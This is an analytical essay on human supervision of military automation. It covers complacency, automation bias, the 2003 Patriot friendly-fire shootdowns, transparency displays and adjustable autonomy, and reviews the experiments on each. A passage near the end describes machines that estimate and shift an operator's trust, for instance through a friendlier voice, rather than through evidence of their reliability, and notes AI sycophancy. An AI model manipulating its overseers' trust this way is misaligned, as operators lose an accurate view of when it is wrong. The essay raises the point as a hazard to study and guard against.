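How often a pilot checks an uncrewed aircraft depends on trust as well as on how much time the pilot has. After a long run of correct identifications, the pilot gets into the habit of glancing at them instead of checking them, and is then more likely to miss the rare wrong one.

### How a good record weakens supervision

The habit of checking less can reinforce itself. Suppose an aircraft makes 1,000 identifications, 20 of them wrong, and checking a wrong one reveals the error half the time. A pilot who checks every identification will find about ten errors, and one who checks a fifth of them will find about two. Both find about one error per hundred checks, so they have the same evidence of how often the aircraft is wrong. But the second pilot remembers only two errors, and may decide that checking even a fifth was excessive. The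 pilot may never learn otherwise in combat, because pilots often don't find out what a destroyed target really was.

Complacency means checking a machine less often than its error rate and the stakes call for. If an autonomous aircraft flying ahead misses an enemy fighter, and the pilot also misses it because they haven't opened that aircraft's radar picture for ten minutes, the pilot may have been complacent. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. A pilot shows automation bias if they approve a shot at an airliner because the aircraft labelled it a bomber, even though the airliner's height and course are on the screen.

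Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, use "automation bias" for both errors of omission, in which a user fails to act because the automation gave no alert, and errors of commission, in which a user acts on wrong guidance. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, instead link wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. They studied the automation's first failure after a long run of correct performance.

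Parasuraman and Manzey trace both complacency and automation bias to attention in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments. Complacency appears when an operator has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't cure it. On this account, a pilot can become complacent without being lazy, by shifting attention from the aircraft that seem to be doing well to the radio, the fuel and the enemy. The same shortage of attention would help to explain automation bias, since a busy pilot can accept a label in one second but may need ten to weigh the evidence behind it.

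Consistently good performance seems to worsen automation bias. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Occasional periods of poor performance presumably remind people to check the automation. Without those reminders, willpower is unlikely to keep them checking. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* (Sharpe, 2025) argues that even elite performers such as military personnel have unavoidable lapses of attention, and that designers should plan around them.

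### Whether checking less is a mistake

Checking a reliable machine less often is also sensible. In the earlier example, the best interval between checks was five minutes. If a new version of the software makes errors a quarter as often, the same square-root rule gives ten minutes. Each error then lasts five minutes on average instead of two and a half, but the total loss from checking and errors falls by half. An investigator who saw only one error that had gone unnoticed for eight minutes might call the pilot negligent, even though the pilot had been checking at the best rate.

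Some research labels trust excessive without accounting for whether the risk was worth taking. In *The Development of Overtrust*, participants imagined leaving a cat at home with a feeding robot while they went on holiday. They could call to check that the robot had fed the cat, but would miss a jungle trip if they did. The robot failed after a number of successful feedings, and the study counted anyone who had skipped the call as overtrusting it. But if the robot is reliable enough and the trip is good enough, skipping the call may be the right decision, even though the cat will occasionally go unfed.

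Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made the general objection in 2000 that a missed error doesn't prove complacency, because even someone who checks at the best rate will miss some errors. A proper test compares how often the operator checks with the best rate for the task. In the example, a pilot who went from checking every five minutes to every ten would pass this test, and one who went to every thirty would fail. Even so, the total cost with the thirty-minute pilot would be about a sixth lower than with the old software and a diligent pilot, so complacency can waste much of the benefit of a better machine without eliminating it.

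*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies such a test to data from a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. Participants whose automation was constantly reliable monitored less efficiently than the model's ideal. But they became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should grow as the automation's good record gets longer. The best strategy in this model was the same whatever the automation's reliability, which conflicts with the square-root rule. The result presumably depends on the penalties the model assigns to looks and misses, so a researcher's choice of penalties can determine whether an operator counts as complacent.

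The objection is weaker in war because it assumes the pilot knows the error rate. A week of good performance is weak evidence about rare errors, and jamming can change the rate within minutes.

### A robot's advice on whether to kill

Automation bias is easier to test than complacency, because experimenters can decide when the advice will be wrong. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested it in a simulated drone mission with 12 targets. For each target, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, half with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant could keep or change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The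 robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, but they didn't know that it agreed or disagreed with them at random.

In the first experiment, 135 students worked with either a life-sized robot in the room or a projection of it. The second was online, and its 423 American participants saw a humanlike robot, a machine that talked like one, or a machine that mostly gave its answers as text.

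| | Students in the laboratory | Americans online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's body made no difference to how often the students followed it, and a humanlike manner made only a small difference online. Participants hardly ever changed an answer when the robot agreed with them, which it did half of the time, so the loss of accuracy over all the trials was about half that shown in the table. They were also less willing to change "ally" to "enemy" than the reverse, so the robot was somewhat less likely to persuade them to kill than to persuade them not to.

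Holbrook and colleagues call this a strong propensity to overtrust unreliable AI. Most participants did trust the robot too much, but following it was reasonable for anyone who believed it was good at the task. The students were right 72% of the time on their own, so a student who thought the robot was right more often than that should have followed it whenever they disagreed. The online participants' mistake was to think the robot was better at the task than they were. They rated its ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85.

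Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have inferred from the frequent disagreement that the robot was faulty, but this would have been difficult. A robot that was right 90% of the time would have disagreed with a typical student about four times in 12, and the random one disagreed six times. Few people would notice the difference, especially as nobody told them which answers had been right. A pilot whose aircraft misidentifies targets beyond visual range would have a similar problem. Watching the aircraft for longer would not help much, so the pilot would need to know from earlier testing how accurate its identifications are.

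The experiments have limits, most of which Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge. The task was not very stressful and did not resemble real target identification, and the participants had no military expertise. Their average confidence in their first answers was only about 55%, because the researchers had made the task hard enough to leave them unsure. Participants who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had been considerably more confident than those who changed it, so a trained operator who can recognise an aircraft should be harder to sway.

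### Civilians and cadets

Horowitz and Kahn (2023; journal version 2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested a larger and more varied group, about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by features such as tail shape. After five practice rounds, they tried to identify ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The recommendation came from either an AI or a human analyst, described as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing, and was right or wrong at random.

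Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the rate varied with people's scores on an index that combined their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. People at the bottom of the index had a 20% chance of changing their answer, compared with 25% for people with a modest background in AI and 16% for those at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident. They interpret the results to mean that complete novices are wary of AI, people with a little knowledge rely on it too much, and well-informed people rely on it about as much as they should.

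The curve is evidence that reliance depends on knowledge, but it doesn't show who relied on AI correctly. Changing an answer is a mistake only when the advice is wrong, and the curve includes both good and bad advice. Someone who never changed an answer would avoid all of the machine's errors but get none of its help. Few people were near the top of the index, and only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing. People who can barely do a task have good reason to take advice from a tested system.

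An experiment by Horowitz, Kahn and Samotin suggests there is reason to expect people who identify aircraft for a living to behave differently from the public. Horowitz and Kahn had earlier seen no reason to expect a difference, which was partly how they justified using the public in their original survey. In May 2025, the three researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the original survey who were no older than 25 and had been to university. They used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide. When the AI advice was wrong, the cadets followed it in an estimated 8.3% of trials and the civilians in 18.2%. As a share of all the trials the researchers counted, including those in which the advice was right, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% and civilians in 9.0%.

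Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' education in warfighting and AI may explain why they differed from the civilians, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a thoroughly tested adviser as for one still in testing, whereas the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. This is a good sign, because Holbrook's participants had no information about testing. But the cadets were also much better at the task, with 77% of practice answers right against the civilians' 52%, and the civilians had taken the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The difference persisted when the researchers adjusted for practice scores, sex, age and background in AI. They couldn't adjust for the timing of the survey, because all the cadets took it three years after the civilians.

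In this smaller comparison, background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. This does not refute the earlier curve, because the analysis tested only for a straight-line relationship. The cadet study is now the better guide to how future officers handle advice, but the nine-country survey is still the main evidence on knowledge of AI.

Neither experiment tests complacency. The cadets had one task and received a recommendation on a screen, so nothing competed for their attention in the way Parasuraman and Manzey describe. Operators in the field have more to do. Kahn and colleagues report that an American army corps using the Maven Smart System, an AI targeting system, needed only 20 people to match the performance of a 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000. Each person would then have to supervise roughly what a hundred people used to produce.

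### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented military case of overtrust involves Patriot, a much older US Army system that detects aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down. In its semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each shot, and in its automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, tells its history in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

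Patriot's automatic mode took its logic from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit by mistake. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, and when the Army introduced it in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. In the Gulf War of 1991, crews used the mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which came too fast for people to control each step. There were reports of close calls with friendly aircraft but no shootdowns, and the Army came out of the war very confident in the system. It then reduced its crews' training and experience. Hawley warned against this in a 1992 paper, without success.

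In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot unit's computer classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. To the crew, a missile appeared to be attacking their position, and they fired in self-defence, as the rules allowed.

Commanders then wanted a second look before any shot, so they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. In the next shootdown, interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer wanted only to prepare for a shot, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. When the interceptor turned on its seeker,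 it found a US Navy F-18 instead of a ballistic missile and destroyed the aircraft. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew at the time what they had hit.

The two shootdowns killed three airmen, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. In a third incident, a Patriot unit mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which bombed the radar in response. The general who later asked Hawley's laboratory for help described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In that minute, a crew had to notice a track, doubt the computer's label, look for other evidence and stop the shot, after a long watch in which the labels had caused no problems.

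By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's 11 engagements of supposed missiles in the war hit friendly aircraft. Simple arithmetic can explain both this high error rate and why crews had learned to trust the system. Suppose that radars track 10,000 friendly aircraft and nine enemy missiles, and that the computer recognises all the missiles but mislabels one aircraft in 5,000. It is then right about 99.98% of the time, but two of the 11 tracks it labels as missiles are aircraft. The numbers in this example are invented, but any system that looks for rare threats in a crowded sky has this problem. A crew that judges each alarm by the system's overall accuracy will trust the alarms far too much.

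A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, examined Patriot's performance. SpaceNews reported its conclusion that Patriot had been given too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets. The task force also blamed poor friend-or-foe identification systems and the lack of a way to combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. The same report called Patriot a "substantial success" overall. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the task force as saying that the problem behind the shootdowns was "not exactly a surprise", and that it was puzzled nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

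People were already supervising the system, although the task force's first conclusion sounds like a case for more supervision. Hawley explains why their supervision achieved so little. The Army had told crews to trust the system without question and trained them largely through drills, which prepared them for the expected sequence of events but not for a wrong label. Crews had little experience because the Army moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. Official policy required "positive human control", but nobody had clearly defined the term, and in practice it could mean having somebody in the operator's chair. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

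By the rule for when watching is worthwhile, the crews' watching was worth almost nothing, because their chance of catching an error was close to zero. It may even have done harm, because having a crew there made the automatic mode seem acceptable. The Army would hardly have left Patriot to fire with nobody at the controls in airspace full of friendly aircraft. The launchers' standby setting was a more effective safeguard than the crew's vigilance because it physically prevented a shot, but it worked only as long as everyone remembered what would happen when somebody switched it off.

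Even a skilled crew learns little by checking a wrong label against the radar track that produced it, so the task force's finding about other sensors is at least as important as its finding about autonomy.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had given the order before the F-18 was hit. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted, since the crews in both cases had done what the Army trained them to do. The Army accepted that the system could be wrong, added checks before a shot, and taught trainees to question the system's labels. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was not much longer than before, and that crews still made similar errors in tests when events did not follow the script.

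### Too little trust

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot units' operations, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask. Hawley writes that the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight, and that by luck Iraq fired no more missiles. Patriots appear to have shot down nine missiles earlier in the invasion. If Iraq had fired nine more, they might have got through while the crews waited for permission. The restriction may still have been right, given how many friendly aircraft were flying, but the harm it did depended on whether Iraq fired more missiles.

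Researchers call relying on automation too much "misuse" and ignoring good automation or leaving it unused "disuse", terms from the title of a well-known paper by Parasuraman and Riley, *Humans and Automation: Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse*. Trust, workload and risk all influence whether people use automation, but individuals differ so much that Parasuraman and Riley consider its use hard to predict.

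An operator can also leave a machine on but constantly overrule it. Suppose a pilot labels each target friend or enemy and gets 80% right. If the pilot's errors and the machine's are independent, the number of disagreements per hundred targets depends on the machine's accuracy as follows.

| Machine's accuracy | Disagreements | Machine is right | Pilot is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 23 | 19 | 4 |
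| 80% | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| 50% | 50 | 10 | 40 |

A pilot who always overrides the 95% machine prevents four errors but causes 19. A pilot who always defers to the machine that is only guessing prevents ten errors but causes 40, and Holbrook's participants were in roughly this position. The same aircraft could go from 95% accuracy to guessing when jamming begins. To gain from overriding the better machine, the pilot needs some way to recognise the four cases in which the machine is wrong and the pilot is right, such as a second sensor.

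False alarms are another common reason for disuse. In the earlier example of supervision by exception, software gave a pilot 67 alerts, of which 49 were false. If the pilot learns to dismiss half of the alerts unread, they will probably miss nine of the 18 real errors, as well as the two that the software never flagged. Eleven of the 20 errors then get through, even though the software detected 90% of them.

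The destruction of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 may show the danger of rejecting a machine's output. The crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and that the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own wrong judgement. The more common account is that Aegis held data showing that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian code, and the crew misread or misreported them. If so, the crew failed to take in the machine's evidence more than they decided to distrust it.

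It is less clear how common undertrust is among soldiers. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%. If so, the cadets' education halved their automation bias but did not reduce their reluctance to take good advice. These rates are in doubt, however, because the analysis seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the participant. Kahn and colleagues say they analyzed only trials in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. But 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, with AI advice in four of the nine conditions, which would give about 524 trials with AI advice of any kind. The paper counts 516, and the civilian total fits the same calculation.

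A cadet who was already right, got the same answer from the AI and kept it would then count as having rejected correct advice. The true refusal rate would be lower than 44%, perhaps much lower. Since the cadets were better at the task, they would also have more of these false refusals than the civilians, so the groups could differ despite their similar percentages. The finding about automation bias still holds, because the cadets started with more right answers and so had more opportunities to abandon them for wrong advice, but did so less often.

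Surveys of attitudes have mixed results. The cadets were more likely than the civilians to call AI exciting and beneficial, but they were also more worried about its dangers, and slightly more of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people. Kahn and colleagues cite a survey of cadets by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow as part of research in which military respondents trust AI in theory but are conservative about how it should be used and overseen. Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed American personnel who direct air strikes from the ground and found that they preferred crewed aircraft to drones, particularly when friendly troops were in danger. Human pilots flew those drones remotely, so the preference shows distrust of remoteness more than of autonomy.

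Participants in *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in ethical military decisions, often doubted that a machine could understand right and wrong. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of those with a robot adviser described following it blindly. But people who are sceptical of a machine's morals may still accept its target labels, because they are more likely to see labelling as a technical matter.

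People's stated trust is a poor guide to their behavior. On a scale from 0 to 1, the West Point cadets scored 0.61 for trust in AI and the civilians scored 0.59, yet the civilians followed wrong advice about twice as often. An air force that used a questionnaire to find pilots who trust machines too much would probably miss most of them.

Undertrust is also harder to see than overtrust. A Patriot that shoots down a friendly aircraft leaves a wreck and prompts an inquiry, but there may be nothing to investigate when a pilot ignores a correct warning and the enemy escapes. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. Officers therefore have some reason to refuse a machine's advice rather than follow it. To measure the resulting harm, an air force would have to review its flight records and count the overrides in which the machine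 had been right.

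## Displays and adjustable autonomy that keep trust accurate

A pilot working with a mostly reliable machine needs a way to recognise the few times it is wrong. Designers can show the pilot more about what the machine is doing, or adjust how much it may do by itself as conditions change.

### What a machine can show its operator

Researchers use "transparency" to mean how well an operator understands a machine's behaviour, reasons and intentions. In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed the situation-awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, which sorts the information a machine can show into three levels that match the three parts of situation awareness (perceiving, understanding and predicting). *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science organisation, describes the model in detail. The examples below are invented.

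| Level | What the operator sees | Example from a forward aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the machine is doing and intends to do | Turning north to search the next sector |
| 2 | Why | Jamming is weaker there, and fuel allows only one more sector |
| 3 | What it expects, and how uncertain that is | Should finish in six minutes, but the jammer may move |

Chen and colleagues don't think an operator always needs all three levels. Someone in a hurry may need only the intended action and the expected result, although Bhaskara points out that nobody had tested this. Leaving out the reasons can be dangerous. Joseph Lyons, whose study of fighter pilots and drones appeared earlier, describes a robot that locates emergencies by combining satellite images with ground sensors. An operator who sees only the robot's conclusion would have no reason to take over on learning that someone has compromised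 the ground sensors, because the operator wouldn't know the robot relies on them.

### The experiment by Mercado and colleagues

The best evidence for the model comes from Mercado and colleagues' *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016). Participants directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles, and software recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan for each mission. In three of the eight missions, outside information such as the commander's intent or new intelligence made the first-choice plan wrong.

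Each participant did eight missions with each of three displays. The basic display showed only the software's plans. The second added the reasons for them, such as the vehicles' speed and coverage. The third also listed uncertainties, such as how fog would affect speed.

Bhaskara gives the results for the two fuller displays and their improvement over the basic one. The first row and last column of this table are derived from those results.

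| Display | Good plans accepted | Bad plans rejected | All decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainties | 89% | 81% | 86% |

Someone who accepted every first plan would have been right 62.5% of the time, and participants with the basic display did little better. Showing the uncertainties helped mostly with bad plans. Participants accepted 45% of the bad plans with the basic display and only 19% with the fullest one, yet they also trusted the software's recommendations more. Neither their workload nor their response time increased.

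These conditions made it easier for participants to catch bad plans. Three of every eight plans were bad, which constantly reminded participants to check, whereas a pilot may go for days without seeing an error. The information on the display was always accurate, even when the recommendation wasn't. Participants could also check the plan against relevant intelligence messages, which gave them an independent source that a pilot lacks when checking an aircraft's label against the same aircraft's radar.

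### Later results

Bhaskara compared this experiment with four others and found that showing the machine's reasons usually improved decisions, but that showing further information had mixed effects. In a study by Wright and colleagues, participants guided a convoy while software suggested route changes. They accepted fewer bad suggestions when the software gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead, but this benefit disappeared when it also showed when that information had been reported. In another study, showing predicted outcomes improved situation awareness, but also showing the uncertainty of those predictions did not improve it further. None of the three studies that measured workload found an increase.

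Showing uncertainty seems to affect operators' performance and their opinions of a system differently. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), an evaluation of another display for uncrewed vehicles, operators performed better when the display showed uncertainty, although usability appeared to decrease. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) found that adding uncertainty did not increase trust further. Designers who follow operators' preferences might therefore remove information that improves performance.

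*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports a larger experiment with less favourable results on how displays affect error detection. In it, 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles in 200 missions. Software recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75% of the time. A simple display showed how much weight the software gave to speed, fuel and the risk of discovery. A detailed display also showed how the software had scored each vehicle.

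With the detailed display, students accepted 91% of the good recommendations, up from 86%, but rejected about the same share of the bad ones (73%, compared with 72%). (One table in the paper reverses the acceptance rates, but the statistical tests and another table support the direction given here.) The students also decided about a second faster and reported slightly less workload. The detail made them better at telling good advice from bad but also more inclined to agree, and the two effects roughly cancelled out for bad advice. Tatasciore and colleagues cite another experiment, by Bhaskara and others, in which more transparency increased automation bias and made people worse at telling good advice from bad.

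In practice missions without advice, the same students had chosen the right vehicle 82 to 84% of the time. Combining the acceptance and rejection rates gives an accuracy of 82.5% with the simple display and 86.5% with the detailed one. The simple display saved them about two seconds a mission but did not clearly improve their accuracy. This comparison is rough, because there were only 20 practice missions and the students presumably improved afterwards.

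Mercado's participants may have caught more bad plans because the display named particular doubts. A note about fog gives an operator something to check, while a tidy graph of the software's calculations can look convincing even when an input is missing. A display's effect also depends on how reliable the software is. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* combined fuller and simpler displays with more and less reliable software. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, the fuller display helped people reject bad advice from the less reliable software but not from the more reliable software, probably because people using the more reliable software didn't examine the display closely enough. Transparency therefore does little to correct complacency, since a complacent operator doesn't read the display.

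### Confidence labels

About half of the students also saw a label with each recommendation. They knew that "highly confident" meant a 90% chance of being right and "somewhat confident" meant 60%. The labels were accurate and the students used them, but they performed no better overall than students without labels.

| Label | Good advice accepted | Bad advice rejected | Average time for a correct decision |
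|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat confident | 87% | 74% | 12.0 seconds |
| Highly confident | 91% | 64% | 10.3 seconds |

The students would have done slightly better by trusting the confidence label more, even though their lower rejection rate for confident advice looks like overtrust. Accepting every highly confident recommendation would have made them right 90% of the time, and they were right about 88% of the time. This comparison assumes that accepting bad advice is no worse than rejecting good advice. If accepting bad advice could destroy an airliner, 64% is worrying even though the students as a group were too sceptical.

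Other studies of such labels have had mixed results. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots had to deal with ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw the decision aid's confidence change from case to case had less automation bias than those who knew only its overall reliability, but many of them rejected all low-confidence advice, even when it was right. *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017), a survey of ways for machines to justify trust, reports an experiment in which a robot's confidence indicator reduced both misuse and disuse.

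### Lowering trust and raising it

Displays are one of many ways to correct trust. *Trust dampening and trust promoting* (Huang and Li, 2024), a review in a Chinese psychology journal, sorts these methods by whether they lower excessive trust or raise insufficient trust.

One method in their review for lowering trust combines explanations with "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept a machine's advice, for example by asking for the operator's own answer first. Another method showed drivers how uncertain their automated car was. To raise trust, Lyons and colleagues had a robot admit its fault and explain why it had done something unexpected. Another study combined an apology with a more humanlike machine.

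Asking operators for their own answer first isn't enough to keep trust accurate, since Holbrook's participants answered first and still usually followed the robot. But they had nothing further to examine. Pausing to answer first is more useful to a pilot who can go back to a second sensor.

Trust also recovers slowly after a visible error. In an experiment reported in the U.S. Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning*, people who had seen a robot make one mistake kept rating it less reliable even though it made no more, and their ratings rose only gradually.

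A method that lowers trust does so whether or not the trust was excessive, which the division into lowering and raising trust obscures. Suppose one pilot accepts everything an aircraft reports and another rechecks every report. A general warning that the aircraft makes mistakes may improve the first pilot's decisions and worsen the second's. Telling pilots which reports are doubtful, and why, is more useful to both. Huang and Li call for methods tailored to the individual and better ways to measure whether calibration has worked.

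### Adjustable autonomy

Designers can change what the machine is allowed to do instead of trying to change the pilot's mind. In adjustable autonomy, a system measures some aspect of the situation, gives the machine more or less freedom according to a rule, and shows the operator the change on a display.

For a forward aircraft, the measurement might be how often its radar agrees with the fighter's. The rule might let the aircraft choose its own search pattern when the radars agree on at least nine of the last ten contacts, and confine it to a fixed pattern when they agree on fewer than seven. The gap between nine and seven stops the aircraft from switching between the two modes with every contact.

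The display is essential because an operator who misjudges how much the machine can do on its own can give a disastrous order, as in the second Patriot shootdown. Lyons's model of transparency, which Bhaskara summarises, therefore requires the person and the machine to share an understanding of who has which task and how autonomously the machine is working. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) notes that in Lyons's scheme the machine can also show the operator its estimate of the operator's state. A pilot could then correct the machine if it wrongly concluded that they were exhausted.

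Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, give a mathematical version of such a rule in an October 2025 model of an officer and an AI system planning together. It tracks the officer's expertise and mental load, the AI's competence, their shared awareness of the situation, the officer's trust, and the AI's authority. In the demonstration, authority changes at the rate

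0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

At the start, trust is 0.40, shared awareness is 0.25 and uncertainty about the surroundings is 0.35. These contribute 0.18, 0.0875 and −0.0875 to the growth rate of the AI's authority, which is therefore 0.18. Maathuis and Cools describe these settings as strict and write that authority must fall whenever uncertainty spikes. But if uncertainty rose to 1 and the other values stayed the same, authority would still grow, though more slowly, at a rate of 0.0175.

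Giving a machine more freedom because its operator trusts it is also risky. An officer who trusts a bad system too much would give it more authority, and it would then do more damage. A safer rule would base the machine's freedom on how it has performed in similar conditions. The trust equation in Maathuis and Cools's model includes the AI's performance, but as printed it also subtracts the quality of the AI's explanations, so better explanations would reduce trust. They presumably meant the opposite.

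Researchers disagree about what should happen when the operator has too much to do. In Maathuis and Cools' model, the AI loses authority once the officer's mental load passes a safety threshold. Lyons suggests nearly the reverse, that a robot which detects a tired or distressed operator should recommend a higher level of autonomy or even take control. Each suggestion suits a different cause of overload. Having the aircraft do more helps a pilot who is overwhelmed by steering, but it does little for one who is overwhelmed by checking the aircraft's work if the added tasks also need checking. Maathuis and Cools' model also slows the arrival of new tasks, which helps in either case.

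### A simulated decision about proportionality

Maathuis and Cools tested their model on a proportionality assessment, in which planners weigh an attack's expected civilian harm against its anticipated military advantage. In the invented scenario, a cyberattack would disable an air-defence network in a coastal city for 60 minutes so that crewed aircraft could get through. It might also cut hospital data links and disrupt the control of shipping.

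The simulation covered an hour of planning. For the first half hour, the officer and the AI learned from each other, trust and authority rose, and the score for proportionality was slightly positive. Trust then collapsed faster than the oversight mechanism could reduce the AI's authority, which later dropped abruptly. The score was positive for 44% of the hour, or about 26 minutes. Maathuis and Cools conclude that the planners should delay the attack, change it or call it off.

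In the model, the military advantage depended partly on the AI's authority, so the attack became less proportionate when the AI lost authority. That makes little legal sense, because the value of disabling an air-defence network doesn't depend on how much the planners trust their software. The share of an hour with a positive score also doesn't correspond to any legal test, since a commander has to judge the attack on the information available when deciding.

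Maathuis and Cools consider the model effective because it behaved as they expected, for example by withdrawing autonomy under uncertainty, but they had written that behaviour into its equations. Such a simulation can reveal unexpected consequences of its assumptions, and the danger that trust may collapse faster than oversight can react is worth knowing about. It can't show that officers' trust would collapse this way, because no officers took part and nobody estimated the coefficients from real teams. It also can't establish that an attack is lawful.

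### Machines that estimate trust

A machine could also adjust its behaviour to its operator's trust. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) proposes automation that does this by varying its transparency. The machine would estimate the operator's trust, using a model such as the Beta model or the physical signs discussed earlier, and compare it with its own reliability. It would then show more or less information to bring the operator's trust closer to that reliability.

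In *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams*, De Visser, Momen and colleagues go further, arguing that people and machines should adapt continuously to each other. They report brain signals that could distinguish people's responses to more and less reliable automation. In an experiment they describe, people supervised several drones, one of them faulty. Feedback about the drones made people's trust more accurate but did not remove the pull-down effect described earlier.

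One objection is that such a machine could change the operator's trust without giving evidence of its reliability. De Visser and colleagues write that a teammate aware of the process can deliberately try to "influence, aid, or hamper" calibration. Suppose an aircraft is right 90% of the time, the pilot's trust corresponds to 75%, and a friendlier voice raises it to 90%. Trust now matches reliability, but only by coincidence. If jamming then reduces the aircraft's reliability to 60%, the voice will stay just as friendly and the pilot's trust may not fall. *PLA Daily*'s warning about AI sycophancy concerns a similar danger.

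For this reason, some researchers count trust as calibrated only if the machine's trustworthiness causes it. A designer can test for that by making the machine perform worse without changing its manner and checking whether operators' trust falls. Restricting the machine to showing evidence about its own performance, without charm or apologies, would also help. Even then, a machine that showed less detail to operators who already trusted it would hide its errors from the people least likely to look for them.

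### Whether calibrated trust is the right goal

All these methods aim to match trust to the machine's trustworthiness. In October 2026, Benk and Sokol argued in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that researchers apply this goal far too widely. They distinguish "small-world" problems, in which people can list the options and possible outcomes, from "large-world" problems, in which some of these are unknown and perhaps unknowable.

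In their example, a hiker in fog asks a decision aid which of two paths to take. The aid correctly recommends the shorter one, but that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips in a storm and injures their head. The hiker was right to trust the aid about distance, but distance was the wrong question. Perhaps the hiker should have waited or turned back.

Benk and Sokol argue that calibration assumes that someone can tell whether the machine's answer was correct, that the standard for judging it stays the same, and that the goals and options are already settled. Large-world problems do not reliably meet any of these conditions. An AI system may even change what its user wants, and so change the standard by which the user judges it. Benk and Sokol propose that people and AI systems also work out together what the goals and options are, and which way of deciding suits them.

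The question of whether an aircraft is an airliner or a bomber has a correct answer, so a pilot's trust in the identification can be accurate or inaccurate. Deciding whether to send the aircraft forward at all and assessing proportionality are much closer to large-world problems. The neat proportionality score in Maathuis and Cools's simulation is a good example of what Benk and Sokol object to.

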